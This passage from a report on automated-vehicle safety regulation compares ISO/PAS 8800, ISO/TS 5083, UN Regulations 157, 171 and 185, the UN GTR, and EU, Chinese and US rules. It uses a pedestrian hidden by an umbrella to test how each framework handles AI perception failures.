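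ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, covers the design and testing of whole automated driving systems at Levels 3 and 4. Engineers designing the whole system have to consider what a robotaxi does when its camera misses a pedestrian, because no driver is watching the road. They might let a lidar channel stop the car for any large object, or make the car slow down in rain. One annex applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving.

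### What ISO/PAS 8800 says about architecture and evidence

The document gives principles for an assurance argument, a structured case that connects one project's safety claim to evidence. It does not set detailed requirements for products or processes because, according to ISO, AI has too many uses and changes too quickly.

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, restates many of the requirements for BSI, the British standards body. Designers must define sufficient measures to make the AI meet its safety requirements and to reduce the risk from its errors. These can be "architectural, development or a combination of both". A second detector would be an architectural measure, and more training images of umbrellas a development one. A carmaker could therefore rely on better training alone, without an independent monitor, if it can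 argue convincingly that this is enough.

The document does offer advice on redundancy and monitoring. An annex on architectural measures in ISO's August 2024 draft has headings for redundancy, inputs unlike the training data, estimating the network's uncertainty and monitoring the surroundings during driving. The annex is informative, so following it is optional. The main text has a chapter on measures during operation, including collecting data from cars on the road, reapproving a model after retraining and periodically re-evaluating the assurance argument.

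Hawkins's worked example is a network that detects stop signs. The right-hand column adapts it to the pedestrian for illustration.

| Step | Stop signs | The pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Safety requirement | Detect signs within 80 metres in 95% of camera frames and place them within 1.2 metres of their true position | Detect people early enough to stop |
| Requirement for the network | An accuracy score of at least 0.90 across set levels of rain, fog, glare, darkness, damage and obstruction | The same score with umbrellas among the obstructions |
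| Data | About 52,000 images, plus artificial ones where heavy rain is too rare | Enough people behind umbrellas, at night and in rain |
| Verification | Separate staff build a test set with hard combinations, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light | Umbrella, rain and darkness together |
| Known limits | The score holds up to a haze setting of 0.5 | Report where detection fails, so that the rest of the car can respond |

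The 95% requirement is weaker than it looks, because a network could meet it while detecting 95 out of 100 pedestrians in every frame and never detecting the other five. A car at 50 km/h takes 5.8 seconds to cover 80 metres, during which a camera taking 30 frames a second records about 170 frames. If each miss were independent, the chance of missing a pedestrian in ten particular consecutive frames would be about one in ten trillion. But an umbrella that hides a person in one frame will usually hide them in the next. Hawkins starts from a permitted number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, which is the better measure, but meeting the requirement per frame doesn't guarantee that the network stays within that number.

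The example also limits false detections. If in 1% of frames the network detected a sign that wasn't there, it would do so 18 times a minute. The decision software therefore has to wait until several frames give the same result. Waiting for ten frames takes a third of a second, in which the car travels 4.6 metres. Section 5 describes a larger version of this trade-off at Uber.

In Hawkins's design, the software that prepares the images can reject a picture that is too dark or comes from a damaged sensor, which can trigger a safe state. That would help with a broken camera but not with the umbrella, which may appear in a sharp picture. The design also has several parallel information channels, one of which might detect the pedestrian. Hawkins assumes that engineers deal with hardware faults elsewhere, so the example doesn't test the part of ISO/PAS 8800 that covers them.

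ISO gave the 2024 edition the status "to be revised" on 10 February 2026, and a catalogue entry lists two preliminary projects to replace it, both abandoned. This doesn't withdraw the edition, so carmakers can continue to use it.

### Override under UN Regulations 157 and 171

A carmaker can ignore an ISO document, at some legal risk, but it needs approval under a UN regulation to sell a car in countries that apply that regulation. Two UN regulations already govern whether a person or an automated system has control when the two disagree.

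UN Regulation No 171 covers the Level 2 systems described in section 1. Bocharov (2021) gives an early version of its main principle, that the system assists the driver but does not replace them. UN Regulation No 157 covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function for motorways. The table uses the version of No 157 that took effect in January 2023. The Council of the EU listed both regulations among those the UN forum might amend in June 2026.

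| | No 171 (Level 2) | No 157 (Level 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Who watches the road | The driver, always | The system, until it asks the driver to take over |
| System limits | The manufacturer defines them, and the driver must supervise within them | Up to 130 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with a barrier between directions |
| Brake pedal | Overrides the system if the driver brakes harder | The same |
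| Steering wheel | Overrides the system with a force of no more than 50 newtons | Overrides the system above a threshold that filters out accidental touches |
| Accelerator | The driver's input has priority | May override the system, but not so far that the system breaks the regulation |
| Dangerous driver input | No general power to refuse it | The system may weaken or block an input that would cause an imminent collision |
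| System failure | The driver takes over | The driver takes over on request; after a severe failure, the car may begin a minimal risk manoeuvre at once |
| Driver doesn't respond | Warnings, then a stop | A minimal risk manoeuvre, after at least 10 seconds |

Under No 157, the car normally brakes at no more than 4 m/s² during a minimal risk manoeuvre. From 130 km/h, it travels 361 metres during the ten seconds' notice and another 163 metres while braking, so the system must keep control for about 19 seconds. Even if a severe failure lets it start braking at once, it needs about nine seconds of working steering and brakes. This is a strong reason to fit a second steering motor and a second power supply, even if the regulation doesn't name them.

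That backup hardware helps after the system detects a failure. With the umbrella, the system has detected nothing, so it neither requests a takeover nor starts a manoeuvre. The original Regulation No 157 required the car to avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view, but a car can pass such a test and still miss an unusual pedestrian.

The rules in the table also affect the accelerator cap proposed in section 9, which the driver could lift only by pressing the pedal a second time. If the cap were part of the assistance system, it would be hard to reconcile with No 171, which gives the driver's input priority from the first press. No 157 gives a Level 3 system more freedom to refuse the driver's input. In the US, where the Katy crash happened, no federal standard gives the accelerator priority over driver assistance, so a carmaker could probably add the cap without a rule change.

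### The new UN rules are not yet in force

In June 2026 the UN forum approved a UN regulation and a global technical regulation (GTR) with matching technical requirements for systems that do all the driving, from Level 3 upwards. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains the legal difference. A UN regulation binds the countries that apply it, and they recognize each other's approvals. A GTR is a template, and each country decides whether and how to turn it into national law.

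Twelve parties, including China, the EU and the US, established the GTR by consensus on 24 June, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, according to minutes reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

The binding regulation, provisionally No 185, is still a draft. A United Nations (2026) treaty notice dated 30 July gives countries six months to object, and the regulation becomes law at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. UN News (2026) had expected it to enter into force within about a month of the June vote, but the treaty notice is more authoritative.

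To get approval, a manufacturer must show that its system drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human. It does this mainly with a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as structured claims, arguments and evidence that no unreasonable risk remains. Authorities can audit the case and demand demonstrations or more tests. The minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) confirm that the drafts depend less on pass/fail tests than on this case, the company's safety management and monitoring after sale.

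*UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, an article by the testing software company Foretellix, says that manufacturers' evidence must cover normal driving, critical situations such as an imminent crash, and failures such as a broken sensor or computer. Manufacturers must also explain how they chose scenarios in which the system has to start a fallback response. The umbrella case would fall under critical situations, but only if the manufacturer or the authority thinks to include it.

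The new rules treat override in almost the opposite way to No 171. Inside Global Tech's example of a safeguard against misuse is disabling the manual controls while the system is active. That makes sense in a robotaxi, for the reason given in section 9. At Level 3 it needs more care, because the user may have to take over seconds later. A guidance document could settle such details, but GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) puts its possible adoption in March 2027, after the regulation is due to take effect.

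The EU has had its own binding rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended them in March 2026. The rules combine performance requirements and tests with safety documents from the manufacturer. The EU's stated reason for the documents is that tests alone can't cover such complex systems.

### China and the United States

China is writing separate mandatory standards for driver assistance and automated driving. Its industry ministry published a draft for Level 2 driver assistance in September 2025, with a proposed start in 2027. *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (Xinhua, 2026) reported in June that the automated driving standard would build on the GTR and add more detailed requirements for Levels 3 and 4. *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026) reports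 that drafting was complete and approval under way at that point. It also reports that more than 60% of new cars in China have advanced driver assistance, so the Level 2 standard may affect far more drivers than the automated driving standard in the next few years.

The US had no federal safety rule specifically for automated driving in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. Its vote for the GTR in June did not create one. According to a Federal Register notice, countries are expected to start incorporating all or part of an adopted GTR into their own rules, which in the US takes a separate rulemaking. Until then, carmakers self-certify that their vehicles meet the general safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate defects and order recalls. Those standards include the federal brake test in section 9, but that test does not cover cases where the AI misses a pedestrian.

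| Instrument | Position in December 2026 | Who must comply | Evidence | Independent stopping path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Published 2022 | Nobody by law | Analysis and tests of triggering conditions | One option among several |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published 2024, due for revision | Nobody by law | An assurance argument for the AI | Optional; development measures may be enough |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Published 2025 | Nobody by law | Design and test evidence for the whole system | One option among several |
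| UN No 171 | In force | Makers of Level 2 systems, where countries apply it | Tests and an audit of safety documents | The driver |
| UN No 157 | In force | Makers of Level 3 lane keeping, where countries apply it | Tests and an audit of safety documents | Not named, but the car must be able to stop after a failure |
| UN No 185 | Draft, in its objection period | Makers of Level 3 and higher systems, where countries apply it | A safety case, tests, audits and monitoring | Not prescribed; the maker must show a safe fallback |
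| UN GTR | Established | Nobody until a country adopts it | As for No 185 | As for No 185 |
| EU rules | In force, amended March 2026 | Makers of fully automated vehicles sold in the EU | Tests and safety documents | Depends on the approved safety concept |
| Chinese driver-assistance standard | Drafted in 2025, proposed start 2027 | Makers of Level 2 cars sold in China | Tests and a review of functional safety documents | The driver |
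| Chinese automated-driving standard | In approval in June 2026 | Makers of Level 3 and 4 cars sold in China | Standard test scenarios, among other evidence | Depends on the final text |
| US federal rules | No dedicated rule as of May 2026 | All carmakers, for general standards only | Self-certification | None for automated driving |

### Should rules prescribe results or hardware?

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US carmakers' group, prefers rules that set a result and let manufacturers decide how to reach it. It argues that this approach leaves room for innovation and has served the public well for decades. The technical case for it is also good. BMW's seven-unit arbitration would probably not have fitted a rule written around a central monitor, and a 2018 rule requiring a second radar could have given Uber's cars two radars that interfered with each other.

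However, a result is useful only if somebody can measure it. The Alliance wants requirements that authorities can assess and verify, and it is concerned about the comparison with a competent and careful human driver. Road testing can't settle the matter quickly. To show with 95% confidence that a system causes fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a company would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. A thousand cars driving 100 miles a day would take more than eight years to cover that distance, and a major software update could make the earlier miles irrelevant.

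Authorities therefore have to rely on the manufacturer's arguments, which outsiders may never see. One example is the sealed Dutch review of Tesla's system, described in section 10, which according to Popa led to an approval under No 171. By contrast, an inspector can check for a separate shut-off line or a physical brake link in an afternoon, and neither disappears with a software update. Lawmakers already accept this logic for ordinary brakes, which must still provide some braking after one hydraulic circuit leaks.

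But a vehicle can have a safety part that doesn't protect against the relevant fault. The Camry's monitor chip and openpilot's panda could both satisfy a loosely written hardware rule, despite the gaps described in sections 3 and 6.

A rule could instead require the car to tolerate a specific fault and leave the design open. On a test track, an inspector could delete a pedestrian from the main AI's list of objects and check whether the car still brakes. To pass, the car would need another route from the sensors to the brakes, such as a second computer or a lidar channel. The inspector would also have to test the car on an empty road, because otherwise a carmaker could pass with a detector that brakes for everything. Two networks trained on the same images would pass the deletion test but could both miss the person behind the umbrella, so the authority would also need evidence that they don't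 share blind spots.
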